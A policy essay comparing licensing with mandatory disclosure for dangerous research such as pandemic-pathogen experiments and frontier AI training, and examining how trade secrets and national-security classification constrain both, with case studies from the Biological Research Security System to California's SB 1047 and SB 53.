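# Transparency instead of licensing for sensitive research, and its conflict with trade secrets and national security secrecy

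## Sensitive research, licences, disclosure and two kinds of secrecy

Research is sensitive, whatever its purpose, if its conduct or results could cause large-scale harm through accident or misuse. Examples include work on pathogens that could start a pandemic and the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments can try to reduce the danger in two broad ways. Under licensing, an authority must approve the person, facility or project before work begins or a product goes on sale. Under a transparency measure, researchers need no permission but must give outsiders information about their work. Two kinds of secrecy limit both approaches. Companies keep trade secrets because rivals could profit from them, and governments classify information because adversaries could exploit it.

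Dual-use research is a narrower and older term, for research meant for good ends whose results could also do harm. It is mainly about what others might later do with a finding, rather than accidents in the laboratory, but the debate in biology has covered both. According to a National Academies review of American policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), concern about experiments that give pathogens new abilities shifted over time from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety, and serious lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 helped bring about a pause in funding for some of them. "Dual-use" is also a very wide label, since much ordinary science could serve a bad purpose, so the federal policy of 2012 listed 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment as "dual use research of concern". AI has no comparable list. Each law sets its own threshold for a frontier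 developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability.

### Between permission and disclosure

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how licensing could work for AI, under the name "approval regulation". Its models are three American regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from preclinical research to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. For AI, Mark and Scher would require approval for training, for releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for offering access through an API, which lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers. At each stage the developer would have to demonstrate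 safety, with tests and a threat analysis, and wait for a decision, whereas under a pure disclosure rule it could proceed once it had filed its documents.

Registration, reporting and audit lie between these two. Through registration an authority learns who is doing the work and where, through reporting it learns what has happened since, and in an audit an outside body checks whether this information is true. In principle all three leave the researcher to decide whether to proceed, but in practice they drift towards licensing. The American programme for listed pathogens, the Select Agent Program, requires laboratories to register and to report any theft, loss or release. The legislation behind it also bars certain people from possessing the pathogens and requires background checks on researchers, and some experiments need review in advance. A register that can be used to turn people away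 is in effect a licence, and so is an audit when a clean result is a condition of release. For borderline cases the practical test is whether anyone outside the laboratory can stop the work before it starts.

### Four audiences

Calling a laboratory transparent means little without saying to whom. A laboratory can publish every method in a journal and still tell its neighbours nothing about its accidents. The public mostly wants to know how large a danger is and who is responsible for it, so a summary may be enough. A regulator needs the full record because it may have to act on it. Vetted outsiders, such as auditors or researchers, need enough detail to test a developer's claims. Scientific peers need the methods to repeat the work.

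Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different amounts of information. Four state bills of 2025 took this approach to AI developers' safety frameworks, which are written accounts of how developers assess and limit severe risks from their models. According to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), the drafts would have given the public a redacted version, while the attorneys general of New York, Michigan and Illinois could have requested the full text. The Michigan and Illinois drafts added a third-party auditor, whom the developer would hire at least once a year.

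In biology, the hard question has been how much to disclose to other researchers. In 2011 the federal government's biosecurity advisory board reviewed two papers on bird flu and unanimously opposed publication unless the authors removed parts of their methods. It wanted researchers with a legitimate need to still have access to the missing passages, so journal readers would have needed vetting to see the full methods. According to the National Academies, the government had no power to make anyone withhold the redacted material, and in March 2012 the board voted for publication of revised versions.

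Information disclosed to one audience can also lawfully reach another. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request records that a federal agency holds, unless they are classified or fall under an exemption, and journalists have obtained biosafety records this way. The agency does not have to seek out records it never collected. So the public may be able to get records that a laboratory must file with an agency, but probably not records that an inspector only reads on the premises.

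### The test for a trade secret

Under American federal law, information must meet two conditions in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) to be a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* splits the second condition, so jurors decide separately whether the information is secret and whether its secrecy gives it value.

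Almost any kind of information can qualify as a trade secret. The statute covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, including methods, processes and procedures, and an archived Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, calls the definition "very broad". For an AI company, Hattingh's list goes beyond the usual algorithms and weights to include training data, computing resources, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a certain capability, or has reached it, could qualify. This complicates disclosure, because test procedures and failed attempts are much of what a safety reviewer would ask to see. A record of failures is worth money to a competitor who would otherwise repeat them, and it may also show where a model's safeguards failed.

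A company can claim a trade secret without any office confirming it. Often no one seriously tests the claim until it reaches court, so until then the company has every reason to treat doubtful material as protected. The protection is limited, since a rival may lawfully work out the secret independently or by reverse engineering, and the owner can disclose it at any time. A government that publishes the secret against the owner's will may owe compensation, but reading it in confidence leaves most of its commercial value intact. Many proposals would therefore give a regulator the full record and the public a less detailed one.

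### What the government can classify

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted to people with security clearance. In the United States the general rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), under which an official may classify information only if four conditions hold together:

- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
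- The information falls into one of eight categories. Weapons of mass destruction form one, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" form another.
- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Classification is more formal than trade secrecy and requires more paperwork. Each classified document is marked with the classifier's identity, the reason for classification and a date or event for release. Release is normally set within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for human sources and key weapons designs. Officials may not classify anything to hide a breach of the law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security".

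Because of the second condition, the order ordinarily does not cover what a company discovers with its own money and on its own machines, however dangerous the discovery may be. The National Academies found only two exceptions, both based on statutes.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, a doctrine known as "born secret". In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson illustrate it with a 1979 case in which the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer had drawn on interviews and public material, but the government argued that combining them was dangerous. The court, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. Independent discovery is a complete defence to a charge of stealing trade secrets, but it is no defence under the "born secret" doctrine.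 Zhang and Henderson think a court could apply the same reasoning to a model that assembles weapons information from public sources, though the *Progressive* ruling does not bind other courts. Congress could try to extend the nuclear approach to AI research in general, but Mark and Scher expect judges to presume such a scheme unconstitutional, as a restraint on speech, unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

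The other exception concerns patents. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 181. Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the patent office can show an application to defence agencies even when the government has no property interest in the invention. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. Orders last a year, and agencies can have them renewed. The owner may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported 5,680 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2016, including 121 issued that year. However, the power doesn't reach companies that keep their methods as trade secrets, because they never file a patent application.

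University science has had its own protection since September 1985, when President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). A national committee had already concluded that open university research contributed little to Soviet acquisition of American technology. The directive, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007), leaves the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that wants to control federally funded fundamental research must classify it, and must consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. Other restrictions need a basis in statute. The policy rests on the view that openness helps American security more than it harms it, even though adversaries will learn something from open science.

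Later administrations reaffirmed NSDD-189, and COGR, an association of research universities, reported in 2025 that the Defense Department had done so again. But university officials told the National Research Council that agencies were restricting publication of work they labelled "sensitive but unclassified", the middle category that the directive was meant to exclude. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, says the directive's premise is under pressure, mainly because of worries about China.

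These rules have little effect on a commercial AI laboratory. NSDD-189 covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, in contrast to proprietary research. Its promise of openness therefore doesn't cover a company that trains a model with its own money and publishes little, and the classification order mostly doesn't apply to such a company either. Unless a legislature requires disclosure, the company decides what to tell outsiders.

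### One company, three moments

Suppose such a company trains a powerful model to speed up its own research in software and materials. It uses the model internally for a year and then decides to release it.

Before training a model, a company that needed a licence would submit a safety case, which is an argument that the model will be acceptably safe, along with its plans for testing the model and preventing its escape or theft. It could not start training until the regulator agreed. Under a disclosure rule, it would publish its safety framework, perhaps notify an authority that a large training run was coming, and start immediately. The licence application would contain the data sources and the design, but only officials would read it. Competitors could read the published framework, so the company would leave those trade secrets out. Classification would rarely apply unless the company worked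 under a government contract, though a licence might make it more likely. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency's licensees, like its contractors, must protect anything they produce that they believe needs classifying and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide. An AI licensee would presumably have the same duty, but the government would still need to own or control the information before it could classify it.

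A licensing system can easily miss the period of internal use. If the law requires a licence only for training and release, the company can use the model as it likes in the year between. To control that use, a regulator would need to attach conditions to the training licence or require a second permit, like the one for operating a reactor. A disclosure rule would require regular reports on what the model does inside the company, how it performs in tests and what has gone wrong. Trade secrecy is strongest in this period because no customer has the model, so no outsider can check a report against the product, and the company can argue that even the model's existence is a secret. National security secrecy might also apply by accident. If the company applies for a patent on a material that the model helped to find, the government could impose a secrecy order, and if the model works out something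 about nuclear weapons, the result may be legally secret from the moment it is produced.

At release, a licensing authority would examine the finished model and could refuse to let the company release the weights while allowing access through an API. Under a disclosure rule, the company would publish its test results and could release the model without anyone's approval. But it could lawfully redact the whole test procedure if, as in Hattingh's hypothetical, the test was new and efficient and any rival could copy it from its basic premise alone.

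The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting", so our company could release its model without asking anyone. If it did take part, officials might know more about the model's dangers than its own engineers, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The public could not inspect the test.

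How a model is released also matters for nuclear secrecy. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if openly released weights contain weapons information that users can extract, the weights themselves might be "born secret". A company that keeps the weights and filters the answers might have to worry only about the answers. It could also fix its filters after a mistake, whereas weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

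## The case for approval before research begins

For most products and activities, the law can wait until something goes wrong, because the manufacturer can then recall the product, a court can award damages and the regulator can tighten the rules. These remedies fail when the harm spreads by itself or is too large for anyone to pay for. A laboratory cannot recall a pathogen that has begun to pass from person to person, and nobody can withdraw a method that thousands of people have read. The argument for licensing is that if nobody can undo the harm, outsiders have to review the work before it begins, while they can still change or stop it.

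Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, argues that it makes no sense to finish a project to find out whether it should have started. He is answering researchers who object that nobody can know the properties of a new pathogen before making it. When the risk is a pandemic, he thinks researchers should have to name specific benefits that outweigh it. Otherwise they could appeal to the unknown future value of knowledge, which would justify any risk. He doesn't want such a strict test of risk against benefit for fundamental research in general, where the benefits are unpredictable and a failure wastes only money and effort.

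The argument is also about who decides. Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues (2007), in *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, hold that no research team, "however competent, honorable, and patriotic", should decide alone to put an appreciable fraction of humanity at risk. Even well-meaning scientists can cause outcomes they neither intend nor imagine, because biologists are learning to alter organisms much faster than anyone is learning to foresee the consequences. On this account, terrorists are a secondary problem, since they cannot produce the basic science themselves and would have to take it from legitimate laboratories. Steinbruner and colleagues compare independent scrutiny of research with the checks society already places on people who handle money.

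In an experiment published in February 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations altered the mousepox virus and found that they had made it lethal even to vaccinated mice. Harris and Steinbruner wrote two years later in "Controlling Dangerous Pathogens" (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that the result immediately raised the question of whether related viruses, such as smallpox, could become more dangerous in the same way. No international rules told the researchers what to do with such a finding. One of them, Ian Ramshaw, called for an international committee to advise scientists whose work had produced unexpectedly dangerous results.

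The mousepox experiment is a slightly awkward example for supporters of licensing, because the team did not expect the result and a reviewer of their proposal might not have either. Advance review would have helped only if someone outside the team had thought to ask the right question. A licensing scheme therefore also needs a rule for handling unexpected results.

### The Biological Research Security System

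The fullest proposal for licensing is the Biological Research Security System, which Steinbruner and colleagues developed at the University of Maryland. It would be based on a treaty and apply to every academic, commercial and government laboratory doing the relevant work.

Licensing would begin with people and laboratories. Scientists, students and technicians would each need a personal licence, valid for up to five years. To get one, they would have to show technical competence, complete training on misuse and have nothing disqualifying in their past, such as a safety violation. The laboratory would need its own licence, valid for up to ten years. Cleaners and secretaries would be vetted but would not need a licence.

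A licensed scientist in a licensed laboratory would then have to get each project approved. The level of danger determines who reviews it:

| Level of concern | Work covered | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | Making an unlisted agent more dangerous; lower-risk work with listed agents | A local committee of at least five, including a member of the public | 45 days |
| Moderate | Making a listed agent, or a relative of one, more virulent, more transmissible or easier to use as a weapon | A national authority, through committees of up to 20 | 60 days |
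| Extreme | Work with eradicated agents such as smallpox; work that could create something significantly more dangerous than any known pathogen | An international authority, through committees of up to 15 | 45 days |

The trigger depends on both the organism and what the researcher plans to do to it. American control lists are based only on the organism, and an influential National Academies list of 2003 was based only on the type of experiment. Steinbruner and colleagues picture pathogens as points on a graph of transmissibility against virulence, and research techniques as arrows that move them. If a technique could move a pathogen into a more dangerous zone, the rules for that zone apply as soon as anyone recognises the possibility. They admit that scientists have no agreed way to measure either property, so in practice the system would use a list of activities. Their definition of a "related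 agent" includes any virus from the same family as a listed one, and the mousepox project would probably have needed national approval.

Reviewers would all ask whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question, whether the organism already exists in nature or is likely to arise there, and whether countermeasures against it exist. A local committee could approve the project, require a safer design, recommend a better-equipped laboratory or refer the case to the national authority. Approval would cover only the work described, so significant changes would need a new review. If unexpected results like those from the mousepox experiment reached a higher level of concern, the scientist would have to agree with the national or international body on how to handle them.

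Officials would check compliance mostly by reading documents. They would look for inconsistencies in a laboratory's reports and compare its records with its collaborators' reports, journal articles and patent applications. They could also visit the laboratory. At the international level, the authority could confine work to a few designated sites with video cameras, monitored equipment and a rule that no one works alone, as in nuclear weapons work. Its inspectors could read notebooks, interview staff and take samples. A scientist who strayed far from the approved plan could lose the right to do such work.

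### What the reviewers would need to see

This licensing system depends on disclosure throughout, although licensing looks like an alternative to it. Reviewers can't weigh a project they know little about, so the chapter "Information Disclosure" would give the international authority a right to all information directly relevant to the projects in its tier. That right would override both commercial confidentiality and national security, so companies and defence laboratories would have to answer the same questions as universities.

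In return, the system would keep most of this information from the public. National review committees would meet in private, and their members would sign confidentiality agreements. The national authority would publish an annual summary, if necessary with an annex that only cleared readers could see. Officials higher in the system would need permission to open files held at a lower level. In rare cases, reviewers might approve a project but restrict access to its results based on a person's profession and responsibilities rather than nationality. The National Academies had already restricted the sensitive parts of a 2002 study on agricultural bioterrorism in a similar way, requiring readers to apply in writing and be interviewed.

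Steinbruner and colleagues expect academics and public health workers to accept these terms more readily than companies and security agencies, which generally think they are entitled to keep outsiders away. They concede that nobody has defined a "legitimate interest" in secrecy well enough to make those organisations submit, and that writing such a definition would be one of the first tasks. In 2001 the United States blocked a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, citing the risk to confidential business and national security information. The European Union and many non-aligned countries thought the draft protected such information adequately. An authority that could also refuse permission for research would presumably have met at least as much resistance.

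### What American rules require

The United States does license some of this work. The rules on listed pathogens, described earlier, have applied since 1996 to laboratories that transfer the pathogens and since 2002 to every laboratory that possesses them. The responsible cabinet department must approve certain experiments, such as those that could make a listed pathogen resistant to drugs. These rules are legally binding regardless of who funds the research. However, Harris and Steinbruner pointed out that a fixed list misses research that turns a fairly harmless organism into a dangerous one, as the mousepox experiment did.

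The government has relied on its power as a funder to control research that might make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. A 2017 policy required a department-level review before the Department of Health and Human Services could fund such work. According to Epstein, the department reviewed four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another and rejected one. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the work was escaping review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. When a review depends on researchers and their funders to recognise dangerous projects, it can fail without anyone noticing.

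A broader policy was due to replace this one in May 2025. That month an executive order directed agencies to suspend or review funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives pathogens new and harmful abilities, and called for new rules. As Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains, the rules, dated 20 July 2026, bar federal funding for such research and apply to any biological agent rather than a fixed list. Projects that might fall under the ban can receive funding only after passing one review at the institution and another by an independent, government-wide body. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have up to 120 days, until November 2026, to issue guidance.

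For the banned categories this is stricter than a licence, since no reviewer can approve the funding. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the bans and likes the case-by-case treatment of grey areas, because no list could anticipate everything. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks this policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Forty projects that the government halted in 2025 remain suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

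Private research remains the large gap in the policy. An institution that takes federal money must now monitor some of the work that others pay for. A company with no federal funding doesn't need approval under the policy, though it must still follow the rules on listed pathogens. The administration wants legislation to cover private research. Epstein suggests a possible shortcut, in which the government could add enhanced pandemic pathogens to the existing list and define them by their properties rather than by name. Work on them would then need approval regardless of who funds it. But a court might find such a definition too vague for researchers to know what the law forbids.

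### The proposals to license AI developers

In 2023 the same argument briefly became prominent in AI policy. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke licences. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung and colleagues released in July, listed licensing among the ways to enforce safety standards on the most capable models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models.

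The case for approving AI training runs in advance resembled the argument about pathogens. A model can develop dangerous capabilities that its developers did not expect, and it is hard to recall once it has spread. Reviewers of a biology project at least know which organism it starts from, but an AI regulator would have had to judge a training run largely by its size, before anyone knew what the model could do. Critics also doubted that the regulator would have settled standards to apply.

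Congress enacted none of these proposals. Mark and Scher later proposed a more detailed version of the idea, in 2025. The federal model review set up in 2026 is voluntary.

### Cost, evasion and the burden on science

Steinbruner and colleagues estimate that an international authority limited to oversight would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One that also funded research on infectious diseases, which might persuade poorer countries to join, could cost billions. They point out that the United States alone had found comparable sums for biodefence. The bioterrorism budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from $53 million in fiscal 2001 to a requested $1.9 billion for fiscal 2007. This comparison suggests the system is affordable, but to show that it would be worth the money, they would need to estimate how much it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Experts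 don't agree on the underlying risks. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* noted that there was no universally accepted method for calculating the probabilities involved in the bird flu experiments.

Evasion abroad is a harder problem. In 2002, the American Society for Microbiology's journals received 224 manuscripts on listed pathogens, 115 of which had authors from outside the United States. Rules in one country would miss much of the work and put that country's scientists at a disadvantage, which is why Harris and Steinbruner want a global system.

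Steinbruner and colleagues argue that honest misjudgement is dangerous enough to justify review, even if a hostile government would ignore a global system and review never caught a determined cheat. They add that routine reporting would make violations easier to spot, and that a government would find it harder to defy rules that all the major countries followed. Their best precedent is smallpox research, which the World Health Organization (WHO) oversees. They knew of no American or Russian scientist who had broken the WHO's recommendations since the programme began in 1999, although its resolutions are only politically binding. But outsiders know where to look for violations because only two authorised depositories hold the virus, and thousands of ordinary laboratories would be much harder to watch.

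The first part of that reply, about honest mistakes, also supports rules in a single country, because a national licence can prevent accidents there whatever other countries do.

Scientists have mostly objected to the burden. In *Science police needed?*, Brickley describes Steinbruner as used to a strong negative reaction when he presented the idea. Even voluntary controls drew criticism in the profession. The Congressional Research Service listed federal licensing of researchers among Congress's options, and warned that all of those options might reduce the number and quality of studies.

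Steinbruner and colleagues surveyed articles published in the United States from 2000 to mid-2005 and found that their system would have affected less than 1% of publications on bacteria, viruses or prions. It would have covered 310 facilities and 2,574 researchers, of whom 185 would have answered only to the international authority and 2,119 only to a local committee. Britain's rules on animal research also suggest that scientists can work under licensing. They require separate licences for the place, the project and the person, and about 13,700 people held one in 1999. But smallpox projects have had to pass review by two WHO bodies that each meet once a year, which causes long delays.

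The burden of approval depends largely on how narrowly the rules define dangerous work. The American policy of 2026 requires institutions to assess all their life sciences research, so the 1% figure is a poor measure of the burden it imposes. A narrow definition spares more scientists but may miss more of the dangerous projects, as the four reviews in seven years suggest.

Steinbruner and colleagues accept that societies may at first choose something less than their full system. Funders could make applicants consider misuse, as three leading British funders began to do in 2005, and journals could refuse papers from scientists who ignored the rules. The United States could make the NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering binding on every laboratory, whoever funds it. Wealthy countries could agree on a common list of risky activities, and the WHO could write technical guidelines for overseeing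 them. Steinbruner and colleagues expect little from codes of ethics unless employers, funders and publishers enforce them.

Local review has its own weaknesses. A 2004 Sunshine Project study found that scores of American biotechnology companies had no biosafety committee registered with the NIH, including about three dozen doing biodefence research for the government. Many of the committees that did exist never met, or gave blanket approvals instead of reviewing each project. The full system would give local committees more money, stricter procedures and legal duties, but they would still review most of the projects it covers.

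## The case for disclosure in place of approval

Most people who prefer disclosure to licensing accept that some research is dangerous but doubt that officials can tell in advance which projects are. An authority that approves projects has to know what makes one safe, and nobody has settled that for the most capable AI models. Supporters of disclosure would therefore let developers proceed, make them report what they are building and what their tests find, and write stricter rules only when there is evidence to base them on.

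Supporting disclosure in place of approval differs from opposing all new rules, because a disclosure rule is itself a new legal duty, usually with penalties. Winter and Bullock's essay *Radical Optionality* (April 2026) describes the "permissionless innovation" that libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer want for AI, in which the government would only enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself. Even firm opponents of licensing may want outside scrutiny. The blog post *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024) calls prior approval "massively onerous" but would encourage independent auditing of the leading laboratories.

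### Judging what nobody can yet measure

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) contrasts licensing an AI model with crash-testing a car. A crash test imitates the accidents drivers have, but a general-purpose model has no comparable set of typical uses to test, and its developer may not know most of its uses when training ends. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure a model's potential for catastrophe. Even a sound assessment can go out of date when users connect the model to other software or find better ways to prompt it.

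Updates also make licensing difficult, because developers change their models often, partly to fix faults, and a licensing authority has to decide which changes need a new licence. Requiring too many new licences delays repairs, while requiring too few means the model in use is no longer the one the authority approved. The Food and Drug Administration faces this problem with medical devices and has begun to approve some future changes in advance. It had cleared 950 devices that use AI by August 2024, so licensing AI is clearly possible when a product has one purpose and a known group of patients, but a general-purpose model has neither.

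An authority that issues licences has to write down a standard, which may become outdated as knowledge advances. The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with an invented scene. A safety researcher is worried about a new kind of model, but her manager reminds her that her team's job is to get it through the official checks. Congress approved those checks before anyone had invented the technique that worries her. The scene proves nothing, but the mechanism is plausible, because safety staff have limited time and a licence rewards them for spending it on the risks the regulator anticipated.

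Regulators can also regulate the wrong thing. In 2010 the biotechnology executive Craig Venter announced a life form designed on a computer. Congress held a hearing, and the press warned of home-made viruses. Guha and colleagues recall that the alarm faded and that a later study found most amateur biologists still learning the basics. They suspected a similar mistake about AI and biological weapons, since Wikipedia gave much the same pointers as a chatbot, and they thought that controls on laboratories and materials might achieve more. Their comparison used chatbots from 2024 at the latest, so it is weak evidence about current models. The 2010 episode also offers limited reassurance, because a few quiet years are to be expected if the feared event is rare.

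### Who gains from a licence

A large company can spread the cost of a license application over its sales, while a small one may be unable to apply. Guha and colleagues point to the drug industry, where competition is limited and the median cost of bringing a new product to market is $1.141 billion. That figure covers research as well as approval, so it overstates the effect of licensing alone. *Preliminary Thoughts* argues that AI is also safer when power over it is dispersed, and credits open-source developers with most of the recent progress on safety. The counterargument is that releasing weights openly also disperses dangerous capabilities.

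Licensed industries also tend to gain influence over those who license them. Research that Guha and colleagues cite links lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations. Officials may also refuse permission for reasons unrelated to safety. On one account, licensing in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing combined with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools to shut out many African Americans.

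Disclosure has some of the same faults as licensing. When the White House told federal agencies in 2020 to publish lists of their AI uses, large agencies managed it more easily than small ones. A reporting duty that is expensive enough will keep small developers out as surely as a licence would. Disclosure can therefore also favour incumbents, though less than licensing does, and Guha and colleagues expect licensing to have the larger side effects.

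### What each approach asks of the state

Disclosure is attractive because it requires little of the state at the start. An agency can demand whatever is "material" and leave the company to collect it. Disclosure also requires less agreement among legislators, who may disagree about whether the police should use facial recognition but still agree that the police should say whether they do. Guha and colleagues compare four approaches, starting with disclosure, and the demands on the state grow quickly after that.

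| Approach | What the state has to do | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Specify what companies must publish, and check it | Reports that readers can't understand, verify or act on |
| Registration | Decide which models count, keep the register and pursue those who stay off it | Criteria that miss the risky models; too many entries to read |
| Licensing | Set standards in advance, review applications, deal with updates and revoke licences | Standards that don't fit the technology; evasion abroad; protection of incumbents |
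| Auditing | Set standards for developers and auditors, and keep the auditors independent | No agreed criteria; auditors who depend on the company; high cost |

Most of the expense in the first row comes from checking what is disclosed. American food companies must print nutritional information, but regulators have given up random checks, and in 1994 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the industry. Sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database, but almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided imposing penalties, which could have run to thousands of dollars a day. To do better, a disclosure agency would need inspectors or auditors, as well as people who understand the technology, but fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022.

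Developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, so they have no explanation to disclose, and a duty to predict a project's effects may produce little more than guesses. An incomplete report can also mislead. Customs and Border Protection left its face-scanning system off its published list of AI uses until academics pointed out the omission. Anyone who had trusted the list would have thought the agency had no such system.

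### A register of models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise between public disclosure and approval. Before releasing a highly capable model, a developer would tell the national government the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the measures protecting it and its test results. The developer would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The registry would not require a licence or set mandatory safety standards, and developers would already have most of the information they had to submit.

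With such a register, officials would know which models exist and who is responsible for them. They need this information before they can enforce any later rule. Guha and colleagues add that a system for reporting AI accidents is of little use if officials can't tell whether two reports concern the same model. McKernon and colleagues would also keep the register secure and confidential where practical, which reduces the conflict with trade secrets but leaves the public less informed.

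The proposal is a little closer to licensing than it first appears. Companies that failed to register would face fines based on their turnover, and customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so an unregistered model would have no legal market. The proposal remains a disclosure rule only if officials must accept every complete filing. McKernon and colleagues cite the Select Agent Program as one precedent, but that program can turn people away, as the first section explained. Their register would also miss internal use, because companies would have to register a model only before releasing it to the public.

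### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would attach the duties to companies instead of models. Their sample statute covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into advanced general-purpose AI. Most earlier proposals used the computing power used to train a model as a rough measure of its danger. That measure misses ability gained from computing power spent after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gains ability this way by reasoning at length before it answers. Its small version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the usual threshold for training. A rule that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

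Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which regulators supervise as a whole because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug rarely changes after it leaves the factory. A covered AI company might report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in everything it is training, storing or using, and on its tests and precautions. These reports would cover the period of internal use without requiring a definition of a "new model".

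The proposal acknowledges that a spending threshold would fail if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller firms, and it offers no good answer to that problem. Such a threshold would fail immediately in biology, where a modest laboratory can do very dangerous work. The proposal is also neutral between disclosure and approval. It treats some transparency requirement as the minimum, but the same threshold could trigger oversight as strict as that of nuclear power stations.

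### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California tried to regulate developers' conduct before it settled on disclosure. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would not have required developers to get anyone's permission. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and at least $100 million of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. If they failed to meet these duties and such harm followed, the attorney general could have sought damages.

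Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier ai development* suggested the bill's whistleblower protections as a starting point for finding common ground among people who had "disagreed bitterly" about the bill but agreed on much else.

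Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They argued that policy should rest on evidence and that the developers held most of it. They cited as warnings the tobacco and oil companies, which had known more about the harm from their products than they told the public. The group recommended public disclosure, backed by outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, but did not endorse any bill. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, also Wiener's, which requires developers to disclose how they test for and manage severe risks.

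The experts' agreement with the academic literature is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because some of the experts also contributed to that literature. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the governor's group, co-wrote the article by Guha and colleagues, and collaborated on the registry proposal. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the article and the group's report.

### A substitute or a first step

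Supporters of disclosure disagree about what should come after it. The essay *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* comes closest to treating disclosure as a lasting form of oversight. Its model is American securities law, under which listed companies report annually, quarterly and whenever something important happens. Auditors, banks and others use these reports to hold the companies to account, and no official has to approve the companies' plans.

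Guha and colleagues explain why the securities disclosure model may not transfer to sensitive research. Securities disclosure works alongside shareholders who can sue over false statements, analysts who interpret dense filings and so influence the share price, and investors who can easily move their money. Most of the people a pandemic or a stolen model would harm are not investors or customers, so they could not respond to a disclosure by selling shares.

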